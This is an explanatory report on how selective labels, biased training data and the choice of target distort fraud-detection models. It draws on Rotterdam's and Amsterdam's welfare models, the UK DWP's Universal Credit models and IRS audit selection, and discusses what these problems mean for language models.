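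Ordinary testing won't reveal the problem either. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating such a model come from the same decision system the agency hopes to improve. A model that predicted 2% for the east and 6% for the west would look perfectly calibrated on files that weren't in its training data.

Adding more facts about each person can even make a model worse at predicting who breaks the rules. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences there lead to the same record. But the police are also more likely to arrest that person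 again. Giving a model the neighbourhood therefore improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving a fact out of a model generally improves its predictions of the true outcome if the fact is positively correlated with the recorded outcome but negatively correlated with the true one, or the other way round. Both correlations are measured among people who are alike on everything else the model uses. For a single added fact, the result also requires that the model's prediction be linear in that fact. An agency can calculate the correlation with the recorded outcome from its files, but it usually has to guess the correlation with the true one. The researchers had the same problem, since they had real arrest data on 25,918 people but had to simulate who actually reoffended.

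Leaving facts out is also harder with a language model. An engineer can delete a neighbourhood column from a table, but a case file might still mention the local office, the landlord or the bus route. A larger model is probably better at inferring the neighbourhood from these details.

Extra information does help if the labels differ from the truth only by random noise. It also helps if the file gives the reason for an investigation, because the model can then separate investigations prompted by a report from random checks. The IRS's audit files record this reason, but Universal Credit's claimant histories leave out the details of fraud referrals.

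### Random audits

The most direct remedy is to investigate some people at random and train on the results. The IRS already does this, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). Each year it has drawn about 15,000 returns at random from groups based on income and tax credits, and examiners have checked them almost line by line. The IRS uses these random audits, and not the results of ordinary ones, to train the risk score that helps select returns for ordinary audits. This prevents a bad score from skewing its own training data.

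Random audits put many honest taxpayers through a long process. The yearly sample had been shrinking when Henderson and colleagues wrote, and there was pressure to cut it further. They used audits from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one system could both raise revenue and measure underpayment across the population. Picking only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment raised plenty of revenue but gave badly biased estimates for everyone else. Even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias. Their own method gives returns known chances of an audit, which rise with the predicted underpayment, and corrects for those chances afterwards. It removes the bias and raises about as much revenue as picking only the highest predictions, but the estimates are noisier.

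Random selection fixes P(I | x) but doesn't make audits better at detecting violations. The audits that apparently missed half of the unreported tax were themselves random. The samples are also small for training a language model. Colorado used 46,000 examples just to draft questions, and a type of household that accounts for one return in 5,000 would appear about three times in 15,000 random audits. A smaller agency might manage a few hundred checks a year, enough to find that eastern and western claimants break the rules at similar rates but not to learn much about unusual cases.

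The audit data can also be out of date. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, the projections for 2022 still relied on audits of returns from 2014–2016. The IRS has also been piloting AI to choose a more efficient sample of returns for its research audits. GAO reports that by August 2025 the IRS had documented most of how the models work but had put on hold a process for validating them. A sample chosen this way is useful for correcting bias only if every kind of return still has a known chance of being selected.

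### Statistical corrections

An agency that can't afford many random checks can try to correct its existing records. If it knows each person's chance of being investigated, it can weight each finding by the inverse of that chance. In the example with random checks, each eastern finding counts as 10 offenders and each western one as 3⅓, which gives 200 offenders in each group. If investigations miss some offenders, the count needs a further adjustment. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* covers methods that treat people without a finding as unknown instead of innocent. Some of these methods use the chance that a true case gets a label.

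Weighting can fail when officials act on suspicion. Suppose the files did record who had been evasive. In the west, each of the 32 offenders among the randomly chosen people would count as 4.5 people, giving the correct total of 56 + 32 × 4.5 = 200. In the east, officials never checked anyone who wasn't evasive, so there are no findings about those people to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the officials knew, and gaps like this are one likely reason.

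They suggest filling the gaps with the officials' judgment wherever experts consistently agree. A later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), simulated a child maltreatment hotline, where outcomes exist only for the calls that staff decide to follow up. Combining outcomes with expert agreement worked best in every simulation except the one built around the method's known weakness. Agencies should be wary of this method, since officials can agree on a mistake.

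If officials acted on information missing from the file, the data usually support only a range of answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that an exact answer requires strong assumptions. Without any assumptions, the range can be too wide to be useful. Officials in the east caught 56 people and never checked 900, so the true offence rate there could be anywhere from 5.6% to 95.6%. Valdrighi and colleagues train their model against the worst case within such a range. In a simulated lending market, it did almost as well as a model trained with every label, but the method requires someone to supply a reasonably narrow range first.

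Another approach uses differences in how lenient officials are. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues study bail, where a judge must release a defendant before anyone can learn whether they would skip court. Their method, contraction, starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, who leaves the fewest outcomes unknown. A model picks the riskiest of these defendants to detain until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. Researchers can then compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear with how many of those released by the stricter judge did.

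Contraction tests a model but doesn't repair its training data. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) goes further, using the nearly random assignment of New York bail judges to build algorithms that are more accurate and, by its definition, free of discrimination. Both methods need officials who receive similar cases. That may hold when claims go to the next free caseworker, but not when a fraud office sends its most suspicious cases to a specialist team.

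### Appeals as better labels

An appeal brings in someone outside the original decision, so its outcome is usually a better label than the refusal it reviews. The trouble is that people choose whether to appeal, which creates a second round of selective labels:

P(recorded reversal | x) = P(appeal | x) × P(reversal | appeal, x)

Suppose officials wrongly refuse 100 claimants in the east and 100 in the west. In the east 40 of them appeal, but in the west only 10 do, perhaps because there is no advice centre nearby. The tribunal decides every appeal correctly. If an engineer corrects the labels for those 50 cases, the training data contain 50 fewer errors, but 60 wrongful refusals remain in the east and 90 in the west. A model trained on the corrected data will wrongly refuse western claimants more often than eastern ones, although the original files contained no such gap.

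Training only on appealed cases doesn't solve this, because people with strong cases or good advice are probably more likely to appeal. Appeals also mostly correct mistakes that harm claimants, since few people challenge an award they shouldn't have received. Appeals are more useful as a warning, because if tribunals overturn most refusals made on a certain ground, the agency has good reason to reopen the refusals that nobody appealed.

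An agency could instead audit its own decisions by having independent reviewers decide a random sample of claims again, including both awards and refusals. If the reviewers worked from the files, claimants would not have to do anything more. But the reviewers would still miss evidence that isn't in the file, such as a landlord's letter that the claimant never knew she should send.

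## What did welfare fraud models learn from past investigations?

Rotterdam and Amsterdam trained models on their own past welfare investigations and gave reporters unusual access to the results. Rotterdam's model gave higher scores to young people, parents and people who spoke poor Dutch. Amsterdam tried to build a fair model but dropped it after it showed new biases in a live trial. Both models produced risk scores, so they are only indirect evidence about fine-tuned language models.

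### Rotterdam

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked them using a model built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, and investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores each year. Some people only had to show bank statements or proof of address, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years obtaining the model, its code and, because of a mistake by the city, rows of its training data.

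The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, marital status and about 20 measures of language. Some variables recorded caseworkers' impressions, such as comments on a person's appearance. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) also lists a person's ability to convince and influence people, the length of their last relationship, whether they played sports, and how often they had emailed the city. A note that someone seemed to have low self-esteem could raise their score.

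The model combined 500 decision trees of up to nine questions each. Each new tree corrected some of the earlier trees' errors. Adding up the trees' results gave a score between 0 and 1.

The training data covered people Rotterdam had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". "Yes fraud" included honest mistakes, so someone who forgot to report a new flatmate could get the same label as someone who hid a job. The city said in its defence that it wanted to find unreported changes quickly, before people had received too much or too little money for a long time. A label that covers every kind of wrong payment suits that aim, but it is a poor guide to whom fraud investigators should visit.

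Such a label can mix fraud with mistakes. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), from the UK's public spending watchdog, splits the £9.9 billion of benefits overpaid in 2025–26 into £6.8 billion of suspected fraud, £2.0 billion of claimants' mistakes and £1.1 billion of officials' mistakes. Calling all of it fraud would mislabel nearly a third of the money. Even this split depends on judgment. The watchdog thinks the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) blames claimants for some of its own errors, because the department's records already showed which other benefits those people received.

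Rotterdam's choice of whom to investigate also distorted the data. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27. People that young made up 6.9% of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative set of the same size would have contained about 880. Yet age had nearly three times as much influence on the scores as the next most influential variable, and the model gave this group its highest risk scores.

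The city had picked some people at random and found others through anonymous tips, the model's own scores, and themed investigations, which could cover, for example, all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. It retrained the model every year on all of these cases. This is the feedback loop that the urn model of policing describes, although the random cases would have weakened it.

### Why a score of 0.5 meant about 0.21

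About half of the people in the training data had a "yes fraud" label. When the city investigated people at random, it found violations in only about 21% of cases. A model trained on this data will overstate the risk among people selected at random.

Suppose that 10% of people with violations and 10% of people without them share some pattern, such as living with roommates and having debts. Among 1,000 people from the training data, 500 with violations and 500 without, the pattern covers 50 people from each group, so the model gives it a score of 0.5. Among 1,000 ordinary welfare recipients, 210 have violations and 790 don't, so the pattern covers 21 people with violations and 79 without. The true risk is therefore 0.21.

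For any score s, the corrected risk is

0.42s / (0.42s + 1.58(1 − s))

The 0.42 is 0.21/0.5, the share of violations in the population divided by their share in the training data. The 1.58 is 0.79/0.5, the same ratio for people without violations. A score of 0.7 becomes about 0.38, so even someone whose original score seems to indicate cheating has probably done nothing wrong.

The correction assumes that people with violations in the training data resemble people with violations in the population, and that the same is true of people without violations. In Rotterdam this was false, at least for age. Under-27s made up 0.4% of the training data. If the assumption held, they could have made up at most about 0.6% of the population, even if none of them had broken a rule. They actually made up 6.9%. The formula works as a rough correction for the average recipient, but it can't be trusted for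 under-27s.

The inflated scores didn't by themselves change whom Rotterdam investigated, because the city used them only to rank people, and the formula keeps their order. Inflated scores matter more when an agency acts on everyone above a fixed score, as Amsterdam later did.

### Changing one trait at a time

To test how the model used each trait, the reporters made copies of the training data and gave everyone in each copy the same value for one trait. For example, they made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in another. They then compared how many people in each copy scored above the cut-off for the riskiest tenth.

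Language had the largest effects. When the reporters set all the language variables to indicate poor Dutch for everyone, people were about 2.22 times as likely to score above the cut-off as when the variables indicated good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. For two people with those scores, the correction above would give risks of about 18% and 25%.

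The reporters also compared the real groups without changing anyone's traits. Parents were over-represented among the riskiest tenth by a factor of almost 1.7, but when the reporters changed the data to make everyone a parent of one child, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the parents' disadvantage therefore seems to have come from other things that go with parenthood, such as having been in a long relationship. By contrast, changing gender alone made a difference of almost 0.02, while women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, so women's other traits partly offset the penalty.

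Penalties also accumulated. A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

Some of the effects came from comments that caseworkers had not written. People with weak Dutch were less likely to have a comment in fields such as "attitude", and the missing comments slightly raised the score in the reporters' profile of a migrant worker. One variable stored the person's language as a code. People with the code 0 were over-represented among the high scores, and the city admitted that it didn't know what 0 meant.

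These tests show how the model used a trait, but they don't show that it was wrong to do so. If young people broke the rules more often, an accurate model would also give them higher scores. The reporters couldn't check this because Rotterdam withheld each person's label for privacy reasons. Changing one trait can also create profiles that few real people have, such as a parent over 60 with a small child. The reporters followed more than 130 rules about which variables had to change together, and repeated the tests on artificial data with mostly similar results.

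The model was weak in any case. Rotterdam's evaluation found it only 50% better than picking people at random. If this refers to the share of investigations that found a violation, that share was about 32% instead of 21%, so of 1,000 people flagged, around 680 had done nothing wrong. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell called the model "essentially random guessing" after looking at a different performance measure. That seems too harsh if it really was 50% better than chance at identifying violations, but that improvement is not a good enough reason to search people's homes.

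Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The city had changed the model's variables four times before suspending it in 2021. The model's code included a script for checking whether it flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it hadn't used the script.

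### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these problems when it developed its own model, Smart Check. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than its caseworkers. Smart Check used only 15 variables, none of which recorded an applicant's gender or ethnic background. It was designed so that staff could see how each variable affected the score. Anyone who scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

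The training data again came from past investigations. More than half of those cases had the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that its staff had to use subjective judgment to apply the label.

Before using the model on real decisions, the city tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained the resulting counts for different groups and calculated four measures of fairness for the first version of the model.

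| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of all those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

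The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but treated Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, since flags on them were more often mistaken. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged when measured by the false positive share, which the city had chosen as its standard, but 70% more likely when measured by the false positive rate. Applicants with a non-Western nationality had nearly twice the false positive share of those with a Western one.

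The city chose the false positive share because needless investigations harm people and it wanted to spread that harm evenly. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. One could object that the false positive share can look fair for a group with few innocent people even if the model flags most of them, a problem the false positive rate would reveal.

### Why the measures conflict

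The conflict in the table has a mathematical cause. Let b be the share of a group whose applications really deserve investigation, and let the true positive rate (TPR) be the share of those applications that the model flags. Writing FPR for the false positive rate and FDR for the false discovery rate, counting the cases gives

FPR = b/(1 − b) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR

The figures in the table imply that b was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. (Both are far above 7%, so the applications were probably not an ordinary mix.) Suppose that a redesigned model caught half of the cases that deserved investigation in each group, and that 36% of its flags were wrong in each group. The false positive rate would then be about 25% for Dutch applicants and 42% for non-Dutch ones. Even with the model equally accurate for both groups in those two ways, innocent non-Dutch applicants would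 still be needlessly investigated far more often than innocent Dutch ones.

So if b differs between two groups, no model that makes mistakes can equalise all three measures. A model that makes fewer mistakes overall can still narrow several gaps at once, so the equation doesn't imply, as Lighthouse Reports says, that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. But this is harder for an agency that keeps the same data and variables, and someone has to decide which gap matters most.

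It is also uncertain whether b really differed. Caseworkers supplied the labels, and if they were quicker to call a non-Dutch applicant's file suspicious, their judgments caused part of the apparent difference.

### Reweighting, and the pilot of 2023

Amsterdam tried to remove the bias by reweighting, which makes some training examples count more than others. Imagine 50 Western applicants, 20 of them labelled "investigation worthy", and 50 non-Western applicants, 30 of them with that label. A model trained on this data will learn that non-Western applicants are riskier, either directly or through variables that stand in for nationality. To prevent this, an engineer counts each of the 20 Western cases as 1.25 and each of the 30 non-Western cases as 0.83, so that both groups contribute 25. For applicants labelled not worth investigating, the engineer lowers the Western weights and raises the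 non-Western ones. Nationality then no longer predicts the label. Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions as in this example.

The city's correction for nationality gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share on the earlier applications, but the gap in their false discovery rates grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and this disparity also grew because the city had corrected only for nationality.

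From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. It was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the original bias. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and the investigations found problems about as often as before. In late November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the project.

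The extra investigations are easy to explain. Half the cases in the training data were positive, so a score at the 0.56 cut-off overstates the risk for an ordinary applicant. If 7% of ordinary applications deserved investigation, the correction from Rotterdam would turn that score into a risk of about 9%. Raising the cut-off would have prevented the extra investigations. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting balances the groups in the training data, but new applicants may differ in ways that upset the balance. Three months of applications may also have been too few to measure the gaps between groups precisely.

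### Caseworkers were biased too

Before Amsterdam had a welfare fraud model, its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men. They seemed less likely to wrongly investigate applicants with a foreign nationality than applicants who were only Dutch. The first model had the opposite bias on nationality, even though it was trained on the caseworkers' investigations.

This may be the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth proved for police searches. Caseworkers may have investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds than others. The city's figures fit this explanation but can't confirm it.

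A biased model can therefore still be an improvement if the staff it replaces are more biased. Amsterdam's first model was more biased against vulnerable groups overall than the caseworkers were. The reweighted version seemed less biased than the caseworkers when tested on old applications. During the pilot, however, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody could tell whether they would have done better or worse with the same applicants. To find out, a city would have to randomly assign half of the applications to the model and half to caseworkers.

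Even that comparison would depend on who decides which flags were wrong. In Amsterdam, human investigators decided this, and if they shared the caseworkers' prejudices, both error rates would look lower than they were.

### France, Sweden and Denmark

Agencies elsewhere have published much less. CNAF, the French agency that pays family benefits, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency has used machine learning to choose which temporary parental benefit claims to check.

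Denmark's Public Benefits Administration runs many models, which combine data such as children's travel history with guesses about who is in a relationship with whom. The head of its data unit, Annika Jacobsen, told reporters, "I am here to catch cheaters", and questioned whether running people's data through the system violated their rights. Copenhagen chose to investigate only 13% of the cases that the unit flagged. Most of the flags may have been poor, or the city may have been short of investigators. Either way, if the unit trains its next models on Copenhagen's findings, it will have no outcomes for the other 87% of those cases.

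### How Britain chooses Universal Credit claims to review

In late 2026, DWP was using machine learning to check requests for advances on Universal Credit and testing it to choose which existing claims to review. Its public statements are easy to misread. In a written answer of 22 October, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the government said that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model that identifies claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

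Both can be true, because the reviews, called Targeted Case Reviews, check whether a claim is correct, and the department doesn't class them as fraud investigations. A claimant whom the model picks out may see little difference at first, since a review can also end in a reduced award or a debt. The Member of Parliament who asked the question also wanted to know how often the models' referrals had been right and how this varied between protected groups, but the answer didn't include those figures.

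CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review* says that DWP already used automation and data matching to find cases for these reviews. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, compared with the 24% the department had expected. At that time, DWP had one machine learning model in use and four in development or testing. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the pilots covered self-employment, housing, undeclared partners and savings.

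The model in use assesses requests for advances, which are loans to support people until their first regular payment. DWP's official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes how the model sorts requests into two classes and learns from the outcomes of past ones. Staff review the requests it flags and decide whether to pay. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) describes two sensible safeguards. The department mixes a control group in with the model's referrals, and it doesn't tell staff which requests the model picked, so they can't simply defer to it.

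The results have been modest. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's top official to Parliament, states that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. DWP has no formal programme of random checks on advances, so it can't measure how much fraud the model misses. It could say only that fraud on advances cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25.

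Fairness here depends on the measure, as it did in Amsterdam. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, but that staff rejected the same share of referrals in both groups. This is fair by the false discovery rate but not by Amsterdam's standard. As an invented example, if the model referred 4% of non-UK nationals and 2% of UK nationals, and staff approved half of the referrals in each group, 2% of non-UK nationals and 1% of UK nationals would face a needless check. Claimants aged 35 and over fared worse by both standards, because the model referred them more often and was right less often.

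DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination, but that it should retrain the model. The IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, examined confidential information and was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This is consistent with the higher referral rate, because other variables can stand in for nationality. Smart Check didn't include ethnic background either. DWP has little data on most protected characteristics, so it can't fully test for bias by race, for example.

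### From risk scores to language models

All the problems with the labels should carry over to language models. One fine-tuned on Rotterdam's files would learn to write "fraud" about people who had made honest mistakes, and it would predict violations in half of all cases. These errors might be harder to notice in prose than in a score. An agency can correct a score of 0.5 to 0.21 with simple arithmetic, but when a memo calls a claimant's story implausible, the agency has no number to correct unless it also looks up the model's probabilities.

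The remedies apply less well to language models. Amsterdam was able to restrict its model to 15 variables, which is hard to do with free text. An agency could extract a short list of facts from each file and give the model only those, but it would then have much less reason to use a language model. Reweighting works on text as well as on tables, since it only changes how much each file counts in training, and it would bring the same trade-offs.

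Testing one trait at a time is also possible but takes more work. The reporters who examined Rotterdam's model had to keep over 130 links between variables consistent. Changing a man to a woman in a case file would require changing the name, the pronouns, perhaps the medical history, and any remark that a caseworker would have made only about a man.

The biggest difference is that a language model learns from other text before fine-tuning, including a great deal about young people's jobs, rent and families. Rotterdam's model could learn about people under 27 only from the files of 52 of them and from older people's files. The language model's earlier training might help it assess a small group sensibly, or it might lead it to rely on stereotypes. An agency could find out which by running the one-trait test on the same model before and after fine-tuning.

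## How does an agency's target steer a model trained on tax records?

A target is the quantity that engineers build a model to predict or maximise, such as the chance that an audit finds an error. Rotterdam and Amsterdam trained their models on poor labels, but even a model trained on correct labels can pick the wrong people if the agency chose the wrong target. The best evidence comes from two studies of US tax audits. Both tested conventional models that score tax returns, so they are indirect evidence about language models. But their data were unusually good because they used the IRS's random audits, which avoid the problem of selective labels.

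### Two taxpayers and four targets

In an invented example, a cashier and a plumber both claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers and is paid even to those who owe no income tax. The cashier claims it for a nephew. There is a 60% chance that he didn't live with her long enough to qualify, in which case the IRS overpaid her $4,000. The plumber reports a very low income. There is a 25% chance that he hid most of what he earned, in which case he owes $20,000, including $4,000 of credits he should not have received.

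Checking the cashier by post costs about $23, the average for EITC returns without substantial business income. Checking the plumber's business costs about $370, the average for EITC returns with substantial business income. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) calculated both averages in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*.

| Target | Cashier | Plumber | Audited first |
|---|---|---|---|
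| Chance of any error | 60% | 25% | Cashier |
| Expected overclaimed credits | $2,400 | $1,000 | Cashier |
| Expected unpaid tax, including credits | $2,400 | $5,000 | Plumber |
| Expected unpaid tax per dollar of audit cost | $104 | $14 | Cashier |

All of these figures are accurate, and a better model wouldn't settle which row to use. The last row suits an agency with a fixed budget, because one audit of the plumber costs as much as 16 audits by post. An agency that could hire more staff would do better to subtract the cost than to divide by it, which would put the plumber first again, at $4,630 against $2,377. A budget cut can therefore move audits towards poorer people even if nobody decided to pursue them.

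### Whether tax is owed, or how much

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, ran this comparison on about 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They trained models on three quarters of the audits, tested them on the rest, and scaled the results to the whole country. Each model could select 0.644% of taxpayers for audit, the average audit rate in those years.

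The first model, a random forest, was trained to predict whether a return understated the tax by more than $200. It did this very well, and only 3.5% of its audits were fruitless. But it picked nobody from the highest-earning fifth of taxpayers and found only about $3.1 billion a year. When the same kind of model was trained to predict the amount of unpaid tax, its audits shifted strongly towards high earners and found $10.2 billion a year. However, 23.3% of those audits were fruitless, which burdens honest people.

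High earners understate their tax more often and by larger amounts, but their errors are harder to predict. A model built to select near-certain errors therefore fills its short list with people whose mistakes are small and obvious. A simpler model, similar to the one the IRS has historically used, led to more fruitless audits than the first random forest (12.8%) but found twice as much money and selected more high earners. A more capable model can therefore do more damage if its target is wrong, because it optimizes for that target more effectively.

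Black and colleagues also tried standard fairness corrections. When they required the first random forest to catch the same share of wrongdoers in every income group, the money it found fell to $0.7 billion. Changing the target worked much better than correcting a model trained on the wrong target.

Audit costs can undo this improvement. Auditing someone in the top tenth of incomes costs up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. When the researchers fixed the budget at $125 million and ranked people by return on audit cost, every model selected low earners almost exclusively, including the one that predicted amounts. This ranking also appeared to raise the most money, $21.1 billion with the amount-predicting model. That figure is probably too high, because it combines the low cost of ordinary audits with the findings of audits that check returns nearly line by line.

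Audits by post are cheap partly because the IRS treats a failure to reply as an admission. Black and colleagues cite a study of EITC audits by post in which up to 75% of people were found noncompliant because they didn't reply, the letter never reached them, or they sent too little evidence. A model trained on ordinary audits would therefore partly learn to predict who doesn't answer letters.

Switching to dollar amounts may not be enough with a language model. Suppose an agency fine-tunes one to write the amount that an audit would recover. If the training works perfectly, the model gives "$0" a probability of 75% and "$20,000" a probability of 25% for returns like the plumber's. The model's most likely answer is therefore "$0" for the plumber, while it is "$4,000" for the cashier. An agency that ranked returns by these answers would audit the cashier first, even though it had trained the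 model on dollar amounts. To get the plumber's $5,000, it would have to average the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

### The gap between Black and other taxpayers

The IRS doesn't record race, so Elzayn and colleagues had to estimate it for about 148 million returns from 2014. They used each person's first name F, surname S and neighbourhood G, and applied Bayes' rule:

P(Black | F, S, G) ∝ P(F | Black) × P(S | Black) × P(G | Black) × P(Black)

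They calculated the same product for non-Black taxpayers and scaled the two so that they added up to 1. Suppose that 12% of people are Black, and that someone's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, their surname three times as common and their neighbourhood four times. Together these multiply the initial odds of 0.12/0.88 by 24, so the probability that the person is Black is about 77%. The formula assumes that names and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. The researchers think this is probably false, but they got similar results using neighbourhood alone.

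They then estimated the audit gap in two ways. The first splits each return between the two groups, so a person with a 77% probability of being Black counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. This mixes the two groups and understates the gap. The second fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises, then takes the difference between the line's values at 0 and 1. This overstates the gap if people with high probabilities face more audits for other reasons, such as lower incomes. The researchers checked both biases using about 2.5 million North Carolina voter records that include self-reported race. The biases ran in the expected directions, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

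The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, depending on the estimate. By the lower estimate, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others.

The IRS audits people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) more than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, but that explains only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers. Around 70% of the gap comes from the difference in audit rates between Black and other EITC claimants, although other ways of dividing up the gap put this share between 32% and 83%. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. The IRS selects these returns through a largely automated process that doesn't use race. Larger amounts of unpaid tax don't explain the difference, since the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants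 who had underpaid by similar amounts.

To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues simulated different targets on the random audits of EITC claimants, keeping the overall audit rate at 1.45%.

| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest true credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
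| Highest predicted unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest true unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The researchers reversed the gap by changing only what the model had to predict, while keeping the same returns and the same kind of model. Selecting returns by predicted unpaid tax also found more money, an average of $10,164 per audit compared with $5,952 with the other target.

An overclaimed credit can't exceed the maximum credit, but there is no limit on how much income a business owner can hide. Audits aimed at finding the most unpaid tax therefore go mainly to people like the plumber, and the worst offenders in that group are disproportionately non-Black, while audits aimed at overclaimed credits go to people like the cashier. By the first of the two methods, about 27% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a child or other dependant, compared with 16% of other claimants. One likely reason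 is that fewer Black parents are married, and the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child.

The target doesn't explain the whole gap. Selecting by true overclaims gives a gap of about 1.1 percentage points, but the actual gap was almost 2. Uneven prediction errors may account for much of the rest. The IRS uses birth certificates to check family relationships, and the father was missing from the birth certificate data for 54% of the children whom Black claimants listed, compared with 37% for other claimants. A model using this data will be less able to confirm that a Black father is entitled to the credit.

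An earlier version of the paper, by Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023), also attributed the racial gap partly to the aim of minimising fruitless audits. The later version withdrew that as a general explanation. Predicting the chance of an error instead of its size raised Black claimants' relative audit rate when the model targeted all unpaid tax, but lowered it when the model targeted overclaimed credits, as the IRS's main programme did. This choice strongly affected how audits were distributed across income groups, but it doesn't explain the racial gap.

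Elzayn and colleagues trace the high EITC audit rate to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration kept the credit's funding in exchange for tougher enforcement. The government also lists the EITC among programmes at high risk of improper payments, which federal law requires agencies to measure. But Congress doesn't require the IRS to put credits ahead of other unpaid tax. Changing the target would raise the share of audited claimants with substantial business income from 3% to 93% and make the audits almost ten times as expensive, though the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost.

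### The IRS's response, and its practice in 2026

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, sent the Senate the agency's initial findings. According to L.A. Focus' *Report finds Blacks audited three to five times more than non-Black taxpayers*, he wrote that Black taxpayers may face higher audit rates and that the agency was considering "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims".

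That September the IRS (2023) told Congress that its internal work had validated the study's general findings. By then it had changed how its risk score used information about where children live, and it was piloting two other ways of selecting EITC cases. KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates* reported in 2024 that the agency had also sharply reduced EITC audits. These were sensible steps, but better information about children only improves the prediction of the same target, and cutting audits makes the problem smaller while leaving the order in which people are selected the same.

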